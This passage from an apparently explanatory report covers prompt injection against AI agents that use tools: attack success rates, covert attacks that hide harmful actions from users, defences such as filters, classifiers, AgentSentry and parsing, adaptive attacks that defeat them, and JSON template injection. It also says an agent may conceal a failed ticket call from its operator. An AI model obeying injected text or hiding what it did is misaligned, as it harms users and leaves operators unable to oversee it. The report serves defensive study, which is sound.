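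Two attacks can have nearly the same success rate but very different covert rates. On Llama-3.3-70B, an existing attack succeeded in 32.1% of runs, but only 2.6% were covert. The attack that Lee and colleagues designed to stay hidden succeeded in 32.5% of runs, and 23.8% were covert. An operator who relies on employees to catch mistakes would be far more exposed to the second attack, but a benchmark that counts only actions would give both nearly the same score.

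The judge's labels agreed well with those of human reviewers, though the reviewers did not check every condition. All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But the competition found concealment in stronger models too. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took a harmful action, its reply also passed the judge about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

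Many agents show their users a history of tool calls, and a user who read it closely would see a covert attack. Dziemian and colleagues consider such close reading impractical because the logs are so long and complex. A shop could not expect an employee to check the log for every ticket, but it could have software compare the log with the employee's request.

### What developers report

Developers now publish injection results with their models, and some of these results use attacks from the same source as the competition. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on 1,810 coding, tool use and computer use attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its arenas earlier that year. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

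Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition was also 8.5%, but that is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, including participants' failed drafts. Astra's 8.5% is the better result because it is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries, using selected attacks. If Gemini's attempts had been independent, its rate would correspond to about 74% over 15 tries.

Results were better on OpenAI's internal test, where Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell by 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%, compared with a 69% fall on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests count attempts differently, which could explain some of the gap. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker, using an approach called GPT-Red that the internal test uses too. A model may do better against the kind of attacker it trained with than against attacks that people invented elsewhere.

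Direct injection is still easier to resist than indirect injection. Astra failed 0.01% of the time on OpenAI's tests of users who try to override higher-ranking instructions, compared with 0.21% for indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation, where attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than those typed into the chat. An operator who reads only the figure for direct attacks will therefore underestimate the risk from tool results.

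Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 vary widely by setting. In a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. In the graphical interface, 200 attempts gave the 78.6% chance of success mentioned earlier, or 57.1% with safeguards. The coding result is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an agent that works through a screen. Opus 4.6 is also several releases old. By November 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) calls the world's most powerful model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

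The competition results show a similar pattern, although the setting where attacks succeeded most often varied by model. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with tools, 3.1% on agents using a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were most vulnerable when using a computer, with success rates of 16.2% and 1.1% respectively. Dziemian and colleagues suggest the coding scenarios may have been easier for the models because they came from real transcripts and resembled safety training data.

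The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Part of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro may come from the choice of attacks. The set included attacks that participants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition.

Models can be ranked using figures from the same test, with the same attacks and number of attempts. Astra can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gemini 3 Pro with Opus 4.5. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 4.6's 57.1% can't be used to rank those two models, because the tests differed in their attacks, settings, and number of attempts (15 in one and 200 in the other).

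### Attacks outside the laboratory

Success rates measure how often attempted attacks work, and there is much less evidence on how often people attempt them. The attacks on Copilot, GitHub's MCP server and Azure DevOps were all demonstrations by researchers. Few incidents have been recorded, and the records are probably incomplete because victims don't report attacks they never notice.

For an operator, the number of attacks matters as much as the success rate. Suppose the shop's agent reads 2,000 order notes a day and one in 1,000 contains an attack. The shop should expect one successful attack every 100 days at a success rate of 0.5%, and one about every six days at 8.5%. If only one note in 100,000 contained an attack, it should expect one success about every 27 years at the lower rate. These are averages, so they hold even if the attempts aren't independent. They assume that the attacks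 resemble those in the test, which may not hold, because a customer who finds one that works can send it again.

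## Filtering and reshaping tool responses

An attack in an order note can succeed only if the model reads it. Output filtering means removing, rewriting or blocking parts of a tool's response before the model reads it. Either the gateway or the application that runs the agent can do this. An operator can label or screen untrusted text, select fields with a response template, or have a separate model extract the data the task needs.

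### Selecting fields

Suppose the order service returns this record for the damaged lamp:

```
{
  "order_id": "4417",
  "item": "Desk lamp",
  "delivered": "Tuesday",
  "customer_name": "A. Customer",
  "address": "12 Example Street",
  "note": "Please leave the parcel next door."
}
```

The ticket is about a cracked shade, so the operator could give `read_order` this response template:

```
Order {{order_id}}: {{item}}, delivered {{delivered}}.
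```

The model then receives "Order 4417: Desk lamp, delivered Tuesday." The name, address and note, which the customer wrote, never reach it. Even a persuasive instruction in those fields has no effect, because ordinary code drops the fields regardless of what they contain.

Higress and Nacos both support templates of this kind. Nacos recommends outputting only the necessary fields when a service's response is complex, to reduce verbosity. This also removes places where an outsider can insert text.

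Each tool has only one template, but tasks vary. If employees sometimes ask the agent to include delivery instructions in a ticket, the template has to output the `note` field for every order. The operator could move the note to a second tool, so that the agent reads it only when a task requires it, but on those tasks the model still reads whatever the customer wrote. The template can include or drop the field, but it can't distinguish an instruction for the courier from an instruction for the agent.

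### What a response template lets through

In both products, a response template can also add text before or after the original response, which passes through unfiltered. Higress suggests using this to explain what the fields mean. An operator who did this for `read_order` would give the model a useful description of the record, but the model would still receive the customer's note.

Higress's documentation also describes a case where a response template doesn't keep the raw response from the agent's application. An MCP tool can return text and, separately, structured content, which is JSON that a program can process. If the operator has configured an output schema (a declared format for the tool's output) and the service's response is valid JSON, Higress returns the template's text along with the service's raw JSON as structured content. With an output schema on `read_order`, the application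 would receive the one-line summary and the full record, including the note. Leaving the note out of the schema wouldn't help, because Higress doesn't check the output against the schema.

The application might give the model the text, the structured content or both, so the model may read the raw JSON. An operator who relies on the template as a filter needs to find out which the model receives, or omit the output schema. Having the order service return fewer fields would be safer still, because then neither copy would contain the note.

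Higress applies a separate error template when the HTTP status code is below 200 or at least 300. According to Nacos, without one the service's error message usually passes straight through. The response template for `read_order` therefore doesn't filter an error that quotes a customer's text. The sample error template in the Nacos manual outputs the status code, an error code and part of the original response. The shop could leave out the original response, but the model would then have less information when a call fails.

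### Labelling untrusted text

When the model has to read the note, software can mark it as untrusted, as Microsoft's spotlighting did with some of the text in Azure DevOps. Labelling doesn't remove any of the text, so it works only to the extent that the model follows the label.

Simple delimiters, which mark where a tool's result begins and ends, have done little to stop prompt injection in recent tests. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on AgentDojo against three types of attack. With delimiters, the average attack success rate rose from 26.2% to 27.3% on GPT-4o and fell from 33.2% to 28.1% on Qwen3-Max.

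Denser marking can work better but may damage the data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, tested both kinds on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 13.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Delimiters lowered this to 11.2%, and inserting markers within the text lowered it to 2.5%. However, the inserted markers also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 80.0% to 67.5%. In one task, the software attached a marker to a file's ID, and the agent passed the marked ID to the next tool, which reported that the file didn't exist. The shop's agent would have the same problem with a marked order number. Exempting IDs from marking fixed the problem, and outsiders usually can't write in those fields anyway.

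Labels may be weak because models have learned to trust tools. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests that in training data, search results and program output are often more reliable about the world than the user is. Explicitly telling the model to distrust the text helped with some models and tasks, but each operator would have to tune that instruction for their own case.

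*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a design for web agents that labels each piece of text as coming from the user or from a web page, and fences off the page's text. Attackers can get around fences, so the design doesn't rely on them to control the model. A separate check uses the labels before the agent acts, so they can still be useful if the model ignores them.

### Screening text with a classifier

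An injection classifier is a small model that reads a tool's response and scores how likely it is to contain an injected instruction. If the score exceeds a threshold, the application either drops the response or pauses to ask a person. Otherwise, the response goes to the agent unchanged. A missed attack therefore reaches the agent in full, and a false alarm withholds data the agent needs.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers on the kind of text agents read. AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a model and collected 339 responses known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and counted a response as injected if it had changed. A second set came from τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents. Liu put the attacks in this set in product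 names, because marketplace sellers write them. The `item` field in the shop's response template could carry an attack in the same way.

False-alarm rates on harmless tool responses ranged from zero to over 90%. A classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool responses. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo responses. PIGuard, another classifier, gave its maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

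A moderate false-alarm rate can stop most tasks, because a task usually involves several responses and the risk adds up, as it does with repeated attacks. The AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 responses each. If errors are independent, ProtectAI v2's false-alarm rate of 30.1% per response would produce at least one false alarm in roughly 71% of tasks, and Liu measured 69.1%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same classifier with working agents, it wrongly intervened in 61% to 65% of harmless tasks, depending on the model.

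To compare detection, Liu set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless responses. The table shows the percentage of injections that four of the classifiers caught at that setting. BIPIA is a benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
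| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

An operator who chose by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard and miss almost every AgentDojo attack. PIGuard's training data included more than 1,100 BIPIA inputs, though not the particular attacks in Liu's test. It also included many of the attacks Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts. Inside tool responses, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, none of which Liu found in the three benchmarks.

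Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Take the shop that reads 2,000 notes a day, two of which contain attacks. A classifier that flags 1% of harmless notes and catches 82% of attacks would flag about 20 harmless notes and 1.6 attacks a day. Someone would have to review about 12 harmless notes for each attack found.

The shop can easily measure a classifier's false alarms by running it on the shop's own past responses, as Liu recommends. It should apply any response template first, because formatting affects the false-alarm rate. Removing field names from AgentDojo's responses cut PIGuard's false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection at its usual threshold. However, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks when set to a 1% false-alarm rate.

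Long responses are another weak point, because these classifiers read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time. Some split longer text into pieces, but for most, Liu followed the developers' instructions and truncated it. The implementation in *LivePI* (2026) samples the beginning, middle and end of a long response, but leaves the text between the samples unscreened. It also screens error messages. Screening happens after the tool has run, so it can block the agent's later steps but can't undo the call.

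### Extracting only what the task needs

A model that rewrites a tool response can keep the useful parts, whereas a classifier passes or blocks the whole response. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a "firewall" that gives each tool response to a separate model. This model removes any instruction unrelated to the user's task and returns the rest in the original format, but an attack it doesn't recognize still gets through.

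Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, start from what the agent needs instead. Their method, ParseData, works as follows:

1. When the agent decides to call a tool, a model describes the data it expects, the format and any limits on the values.
2. Software makes the call.
3. A model extracts from the response only the data that fit the description.
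4. The agent reads the extracted data and never sees the original response.

For the cracked lamp, the description might be "item name and delivery date", so the extracting model would leave out the note. If the employee asked for delivery instructions, the description could be "where the courier should leave the parcel", and the model would return "next door" and nothing else the customer wrote. A response template can't adjust to the task like this.

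When a task needs a long piece of free text, such as an email to summarize, extraction may keep the attack. Yu and colleagues added CheckTool for these cases. It gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, another step removes the part that prompted the call, or the software rejects the tool response.

Yu and colleagues tested the combination on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with three fixed attacks. The table gives results under the strongest attack and without any attack.

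| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32b | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

Their headline averages without a defence are lower, at 8% to 10%, because they include a run with no attacks, where the attack success rate is zero by definition.

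With this protection, the agents completed 22% to 46% fewer harmless tasks. On Qwen3-32b, most of the loss came from CheckTool, which often mistook ordinary data for an attack and removed it. With ParseData alone, and with the extracting model also able to see the conversation, Qwen3-32b completed 72.2% of harmless tasks. The average attack success rate, including the run without attacks, was 0.7%, compared with 10.3% for no defence. ParseData alone may be the better choice for a shop whose agent rarely needs long free text.

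Extraction can still pass on false data, which these success rates don't capture. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor. If an attacker has planted a false email address for the doctor, the defence passes it on because it has the right format and is the kind of data the task needs. An output schema would accept it for the same reason. AgentDojo mainly tests whether an attack triggers an unauthorized tool call, so it barely measures whether false values get into authorized ones.

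The extracting model also reads the attacker's text, so an injection may influence what it returns. A short answer in a strict format leaves much less room for this than a summary does. Designs that separate planning from reading go further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls.

### Testing whether the text changed the next call

AgentSentry, the defence that Zhang and colleagues designed, removes text only after testing its effect on the agent. In the earlier notation, let $r_1$ be a tool's result and $\tilde r_1$ the same result without its suspected instructions. AgentSentry compares

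$$c_2 = f(q, c_1, r_1) \quad \text{with} \quad \tilde c_2 = f(q, c_1, \tilde r_1)$$

If the agent proposes the same call either way, the user's request and the remaining data are enough to explain it. If the call changes, it depended on the suspicious text. The comparison takes several steps:

1. The agent reads the result and proposes its next call, which AgentSentry holds back.
2. AgentSentry replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether the result tries to control the agent. The model quotes any text that does, and gives the call this text would lead to.
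3. Ordinary code removes the quoted text from the result and keeps the rest.
4. The model runs again on the cleaned result, once with the user's request and once with the fixed question.
5. If the calls from steps 1 and 2 both disappear, AgentSentry treats the proposed call as the product of an attack. The agent then continues from the cleaned result.

In one test case, a user asked an agent to add a lunch event to a calendar, and an existing event's description told the agent to forward the user's unread email. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and creating the event. AgentSentry had already found the instruction, but it allowed both calls because the agent still proposed them with the instruction removed. The agent then proposed reading the unread email. With the instruction removed, the agent no longer proposed that call, so AgentSentry withheld the call, and the agent finished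 the task.

AgentSentry also watches for influence that builds up over three results, and for a call that an earlier result had tried to cause. On AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases per model, the results were:

| Model | Average attack success, no defence | Average attack success, with AgentSentry | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, with AgentSentry | False alarms |
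|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0% | 78.4% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.9% | 0% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% | 0% | 85.6% | 80.4% | 4.1% |

AgentSentry reduced task completion far less than tool-result parsing did, though the two studies used different models. Much of the benefit came from letting the agent continue after an alarm. On the office tasks with Qwen3-Max, the agent completed 92.3% of attacked tasks when it continued from the cleaned result, but 55.4% when AgentSentry stopped it.

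The main drawback is delay. Harmless tasks on Qwen3-Max took 38.0 seconds on average instead of 17.1, and used two and a half times as many tokens. This overhead applies to every task, while the benefit depends on how often attacks would otherwise succeed. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo are old models, and a newer one that already resists most injections would gain less.

No successes in 949 cases is also limited evidence, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends to 0.39%. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would have a 54% chance of at least one success.

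Zhang and colleagues also built 96 longer attacks, in which the instruction took effect after a delay, passed through the agent's memory, or was spread over several sources. Eleven (11.5%) succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless tasks. AgentSentry did worse as the gap between the injection and the harmful call grew, because it has to find the original injected text to remove it.

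### Combining defences

Using several filters seems natural if none catches everything. Chen and colleagues tested 13 defences on AgentDojo, alone and combined, in 66 setups including one with no defence. They ran each setup on Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 times without an attack and 240 times with one. Some of the defences act on tool calls instead of text. A tool filter limits which tools the agent can use for a task, and an action check compares each proposed call with the user's request.

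| Defences | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 15 s |
| Delimiters, tool filter | 0.4% | 77.5% | 23 s |
| Inserted markers, text cleaner | 2.9% | 57.5% | 546 s |
| Action check, text cleaner | 0.0% | 50.0% | 935 s |
| Inserted markers, two text cleaners, action check | 0.0% | 5.0% | 11 s |

The last setup blocked every attack but completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. Its running time was short, probably because it failed early. The attack success rate alone would have made this setup look excellent, since an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack.

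Chen and colleagues traced 30 of its 38 failed tasks to defences interfering with one another, and only 6 to a single defence. In a separate test of two of these defences, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence, a text cleaner, skips anything shorter than eight characters, so it would normally have left the title unchanged. But the other defence had inserted markers that made the title longer, so the cleaner removed "Help" as an instruction and the agent wrote "me". Running the cleaner before adding the markers solved the problem.

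Gemini's 5.0% completion rate partly reflects the model itself. With the same four defences, Qwen-Max completed 47.5% of harmless tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 50.0%, though both completed more than three-quarters without them. Preserving information about where each piece of cleaned text came from raised Gemini's rate to 35.0%, and still no attack succeeded.

The pair in the second row did much better, probably mostly because of the tool filter. The filter alone reduced the attack success rate to 4.2%, while delimiters alone left it at 11.2%. The filter works even if the injected text misleads the model, because the agent can't use a tool that the filter has removed.

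### Attacks designed for the defence

Most of these rates come from attacks written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences which do well against fixed attacks tend to fail against attackers who adapt to them. Liu's classifier tests and Yu and colleagues' parsing tests used only fixed attacks, so their results show how the defences might do against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Liu therefore calls the detection rates upper bounds.

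The tests of AgentSentry and of combined defences did include adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues prepared 36 attacks aimed at particular parts of AgentSentry. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those still worked with AgentSentry running. Chen and colleagues ran 100 attacks tailored to each of three setups. The success rate rose from 0.4% to 8.0% for delimiters with the tool filter, from zero to 11.0% for the action check with a text cleaner, and from zero to 8.0% for the four defences together. The four defences were therefore no safer than delimiters with the tool filter, although they prevented the agent from doing nearly all its useful work.

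Chen and colleagues also had a model search for attacks, with up to five attempts per task and feedback after each one. The model got past each of the three setups in one task out of eight to ten. These samples are too small to rank the setups, but the search needed very few attempts to beat defences that had looked almost perfect.

The attacks it chose often looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details or an updated contact link. Both attacks that got past AgentSentry similarly presented a false recipient as a fact. Like the doctor's false email address, these attacks contain no instruction for a filter to find.

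## How values placed in a body template change the request

Text that no filter would flag can still break the agent's next request if the software pastes it into a body template without escaping it.

### How software fills in a template

A call to `open_ticket` goes through five steps:

1. The software receives the model's arguments as JSON, in which each value has a name and correct quoting.
2. It decodes them and now holds the order number, the priority and the note as three separate values.
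3. It goes through the body template and replaces each placeholder with the text of the matching value.
4. It sends the finished text to the ticket service.
5. The ticket service parses the text, using the punctuation to separate the fields.

Cloud APIM's *HTTP Functions*, a gateway manual page, describes the same process, in which values replace placeholders in the URL, headers and body. One of its examples, a tool that creates a support ticket, has a body template much like the shop's.

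The third step loses information. Before it, the software knows exactly which characters belong to the note. Afterwards, it has one continuous piece of text. If $t_0$ to $t_3$ are the fixed parts of the template and $v_1$ to $v_3$ are the three values, the body is

$$b = t_0 \, v_1 \, t_1 \, v_2 \, t_2 \, v_3 \, t_3$$

The ticket service receives only $b$, not the template. It uses quotation marks to find the end of the note, and it can't distinguish a quotation mark the customer typed from one the operator typed.

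Escaping solves this by replacing each character that has a special meaning with a code for the character itself. In JSON, the code for a quotation mark is a backslash followed by the mark. Let $Q$ be a quotation mark and $e$ an escaping function. The function is correct if, for every text $v$,

$$\text{parse}(Q \, e(v) \, Q) = v$$

The service then recovers exactly the text that the software inserted, whatever it contains.

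The right escaping function depends on the format of the body. Web forms, for example, separate fields with an ampersand, which has no special meaning in JSON. A value escaped for JSON can therefore still change the fields in a form.

### A note that contains quotation marks

Suppose an employee phones the customer to ask whether a replacement lamp would be acceptable, then tells the agent to record the answer in a ticket. The model sets `note` to `Said "yes".` and the software pastes that into the template:

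```
{"order_id": "4417", "priority": 2, "note": "Said "yes"."}
```

The ticket service reads the first two fields correctly. At `note`, an opening quotation mark starts a text value. The next quotation mark, just before "yes", ends that value, so the note is "Said" followed by a space. JSON allows only a comma or the closing brace at this point, but the next character is "y", so the parser rejects the whole body, including the two correct fields.

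With escaping, the body would be:

```
{"order_id": "4417", "priority": 2, "note": "Said \"yes\"."}
```

The parser treats each backslash and quotation mark as one character of the note and stores `Said "yes".` without the backslashes.

Quotation marks aren't the only problem. The table shows what happens to four notes if the software doesn't escape them.

| Note | Text in the body | What the service gets |
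|---|---|---|
| `Shade cracked.` | `"Shade cracked."` | The same note |
| `Said "yes".` | `"Said "yes"."` | An error |
| `Black\navy shade` | `"Black\navy shade"` | "Black", a line break, "avy shade" |
| Two lines of text | A line break between the quotation marks | An error from a strict parser |

The service accepts the third note without an error but stores the wrong text. The customer used a backslash where most people would use a slash, and in JSON, a backslash followed by "n" means a line break.

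The result for the fourth note depends on the service. The JSON standard requires control characters such as line breaks and tabs to be escaped inside text values (Aikido, 2026). However, JsonCpp, a C++ library, accepted unescaped ones until version 1.9.7. A faulty template could therefore work for years and then fail when the service updates its parser.

Language models often produce quotation marks and line breaks, so a template that worked with short, simple values may fail when a model supplies the values. Users of Make, a platform for automating work between web services, have had this problem. A reply in the forum thread *The provided JSON body content is not valid JSON* explains that Make's HTTP body field doesn't automatically escape inserted values, and that output from an AI module can break the JSON.

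An agent may hide the problem from its operator. When the service returns an error, the model may retry without the quotation marks. The employee then sees an open ticket and has no reason to suspect a fault. The model might also add backslashes to the note, which works until someone repairs the template. The software then escapes those backslashes too, so they appear in the stored note. The model should therefore supply plain text, and the software should escape it.

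### Values written to change the body

An accidental quotation mark usually produces invalid JSON. Someone who knows or guesses the template could instead write a value that keeps the body valid but changes its structure. The service would then read part of the value as fields, as if the operator had written them. For `open_ticket`, the value could add a field that the operator never meant to send, or a second `priority` field. JSON parsers handle repeated names differently, and many keep the last value.

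The `priority` placeholder is even more exposed because it has no quotation marks around it. A value inserted there is already outside any text value, so escaping quotation marks doesn't contain it. The software has to make sure the value is a number, which is one purpose of schema validation.

This kind of attack only requires the model to copy the customer's words into the ticket. An injection classifier isn't designed to catch a note that only contains misleading punctuation. But the attack is less dependable because the model may paraphrase the note or tidy up its punctuation.

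Software that copies values directly has no such uncertainty. CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, records a case in *Bitwarden Server < 2026.5.0 JSON Injection via Webhook Templates* (2026). Bitwarden is a password manager that organizations can run themselves. It can send webhooks, which are automatic HTTP requests that notify other systems of events. An organization writes a template for the message, and the server fills in details such as the name of the user involved.

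Bitwarden's server inserted members' display names into messages for an organization's chat and security monitoring systems without escaping the names for JSON. Members choose their own display names, so a member could add fields to those messages. The receiving systems couldn't distinguish the added fields from genuine ones. Bitwarden fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.0.

The flaw has a low CVE severity rating, 3.5 out of 10. An attacker needed an account and an organization whose template used a member's name, and the flaw exposed no data. The rating might not apply to an agent's tool, because a false field in a request that issues a refund does different damage from a false entry in a security log.

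Bitwarden's webhooks aren't AI agent tools, and no published advisory appears to describe the same flaw in an agent tool's body template. The published flaws in agents' HTTP tools concern other parts of the request. For example, *CVE-2026-29791* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source flaws, covers a gateway that failed to clean values in the path, query and headers.

The lack of advisories is only weak evidence that agents' body templates are safe. Catalogues such as CVE cover flaws in products, but the shop's operator wrote the `open_ticket` template. If the gateway does what its manual describes, the mistake in the template is the shop's, and nobody would normally publish an advisory about it.

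### What current products do

Several products offer a safe way to fill a body, but their examples often use the unsafe one. The manual for Google's MCP Toolbox has a template with a person's name as a plain placeholder inside quotation marks. It recommends the `json` function, which converts a value to JSON, for "complex parameters (such as arrays)", so an operator could easily conclude that ordinary text doesn't need it.

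The `json` function adds its own quotation marks to text, so the template must not have any around the placeholder. In Google's example of this mistake, the template puts quotation marks around a nickname that also goes through `json`, and the output is `""Kat""`. A parser reads the first two marks as an empty text value, then stops at the letter "K". A later preview of Google's manual keeps this example and the unquoted placeholder.

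Doubled quotation marks are the less dangerous of the two mistakes because they break the request for every nickname, so the operator would find the error the first time anyone tested the tool. A plain placeholder works for "Katherine" and nearly every other name, and fails only when someone enters a name like `Katherine "Kat" Jones`.

One Higress example has both kinds of placeholder. Its body contains a search query, a set of filters and a limit on the number of results. The filters go through a function called `toJson` because they are a structured object, and pasting them in as text would fail immediately. The query is a plain placeholder inside quotation marks, even though it is free text and therefore the value most likely to contain a stray quotation mark.

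Higress can also build the body without a template. If the operator sets `argsToJsonBody` to true, the gateway sends the arguments as a JSON object. An existing template takes precedence, so the setting has no effect until the operator deletes the template.

The Nacos manual's advice to escape quotes in a handwritten body is easy to misread, because Nacos stores the template as a text value inside a JSON configuration. The shop's template would look like this:

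```
"body": "{\"order_id\": \"{{ .args.order_id }}\", \"priority\": {{ .args.priority }}, \"note\": \"{{ .args.note }}\"}"
```

The backslashes in the template only protect the operator's own quotation marks inside the configuration, and don't escape the note. The gateway removes them when it loads the configuration, which leaves the original template with a plain placeholder for the note. The order-creation example in the manual has the same form, and the upcoming version of the Nacos manual keeps both the example and the advice. Cloud APIM's ticket example also has backslashes of this kind.

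Cloud APIM's page doesn't specify whether the gateway escapes values. In its ticket example, the priority is optional, but the body template always includes that field. If the model omits it, the service may receive an empty value or the placeholder itself, and neither is a permitted priority.

Agora checks templates when an operator saves them and rejects any placeholder that doesn't match a declared parameter. This catches misspelled names, but it can't catch a quotation mark inside a value, because the values don't exist yet. Agora's manual also puts quotation marks around a placeholder for a true-or-false value. If the platform fills it in literally, the service receives the text "true" instead of the JSON value `true`, and some services treat these differently.

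A user of Oracle's AI Agent Studio reported the opposite problem in *OIC Integration call from AI Agent Studio External Rest Tool*, a post on Oracle's forum. The user's template had quotation marks around a return number, but the software sent the number without them, and the receiving service failed with an error. A template therefore doesn't reliably show what the software will send.

Other designs make the safe choice the default. Templates in Dependency-Track, which monitors software components, escape values for JSON unless the operator chooses otherwise, so a forgotten function call can't cause the problem. This default would be wrong for a plain-text email, where readers would see the backslashes.

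Klaviyo stores the body template as a JSON object rather than as text and allows variables only in the object's text values, so the template can't contain broken punctuation. A simple way to fill it safely is to insert each value into the object and then convert the whole object to text. Klaviyo's documentation doesn't specify the order of these steps, which can affect whether a value changes the structure of the request.

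University of Cambridge's *use dict directly rather than string template, as this caused encoding issues* describes a repair to code that broke when values contained quotation marks or other special characters. The original code converted a dictionary (a Python structure with named fields) to text, pasted in the values, and converted the result back into a dictionary. The repaired code keeps the dictionary throughout and produces JSON only at the end.

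### Building an object and serializing it once

The same repair works for the shop. Here is `open_ticket` written both ways in Python. The first version fills in a text template:

```python
body = TEMPLATE.replace("{{order_id}}", order_id)
body = body.replace("{{priority}}", str(priority))
body = body.replace("{{note}}", note)
```

The second builds an object and serializes it:

```python
ticket = {"order_id": order_id, "priority": priority, "note": note}
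body = json.dumps(ticket)
```

`json.dumps` is Python's standard function for turning an object into JSON text. It receives the note as a single value, so the note's start and end are clear, and it adds the quotation marks and escapes. For `Said "yes".`, it produces the correct body shown earlier. It also escapes backslashes and line breaks, so the operator doesn't have to know which characters are special.

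The second version also handles the priority better. The function writes the number 2 as 2, but writes any text the model supplies as a quoted text value. The ticket service may reject a text priority, but that text can't add a field.

The code should name the fields one by one, as it does here. Serializing all of the model's arguments would take less code, but it could forward an argument that the operator never declared. The JSON would still be valid, and the service might act on the extra field.

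It is also important to serialize only once. If the software serializes the finished body a second time, the service receives one long text value that happens to contain JSON, instead of an object with three fields. Some services do expect JSON inside a text value. Then each layer needs its own serialization, and the escapes accumulate:

```
{"payload": "{\"note\": \"Said \\\"yes\\\".\"}"}
```

Each quotation mark around "yes" now has three backslashes before it. Few people would get this right by hand, but two calls to `json.dumps` produce it correctly.

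An operator who uses a gateway may not be able to add Python code. In Higress, the operator can get the same effect by deleting the body template and setting `argsToJsonBody` to true. This works when the service expects a flat list of fields with the same names as the arguments.

Many services expect a body structured differently from the automatic one, which is the main reason to keep a template. In Nacos's two configurations for its order-creation service, the handwritten template puts the note inside a nested object called `extra`, while the automatic version makes it a separate argument alongside the product number and the count. A service that looks for the note inside `extra` wouldn't find it in the automatic version. A template is also useful for fixed fields that the model shouldn't control, such as the name of the department that handles the ticket, and for bodies in formats other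 than JSON.

A template can still be safe if every value goes through the conversion function. In Higress, the shop's template would become:

```
{"order_id": {{toJson .args.order_id}}, "priority": {{toJson .args.priority}}, "note": {{toJson .args.note}}}
```

The template no longer has quotation marks around the placeholders because `toJson` adds them where needed. To put fixed text such as "Phone call:" before the note, the template should join the two and then convert the result. Otherwise, the function would add quotation marks in the middle of the text. Unlike serializing an object, this approach is safe only if the operator remembers to use the function at every placeholder, including any added later.

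Operators can test for these faults without reading any code. They can send a note that contains a quotation mark, a backslash and a line break, then check the stored ticket, which should match the original exactly. Agora's test function, which runs a tool with sample inputs, would suit this check, although the check isn't on the manual's list of things to verify.

Serialization doesn't help if an injected instruction has already led the model to supply the wrong value.

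### Values that run as templates

A different and often more serious flaw arises when software treats the value itself as a template instead of inserting it into a fixed one. Template languages have expressions that look up settings, call functions and make decisions, and any such expression in the value then runs on the operator's machine.

In a normal request, the operator writes a template $t$ and the model supplies a value $v$. The template engine, the component that fills in templates, evaluates the expressions in $t$ and copies $v$ as plain text, even if $v$ contains double braces. The flaw occurs when the software joins $v$ to the template before the engine runs, or passes $v$ in place of $t$, because the engine then evaluates any expressions in $v$.

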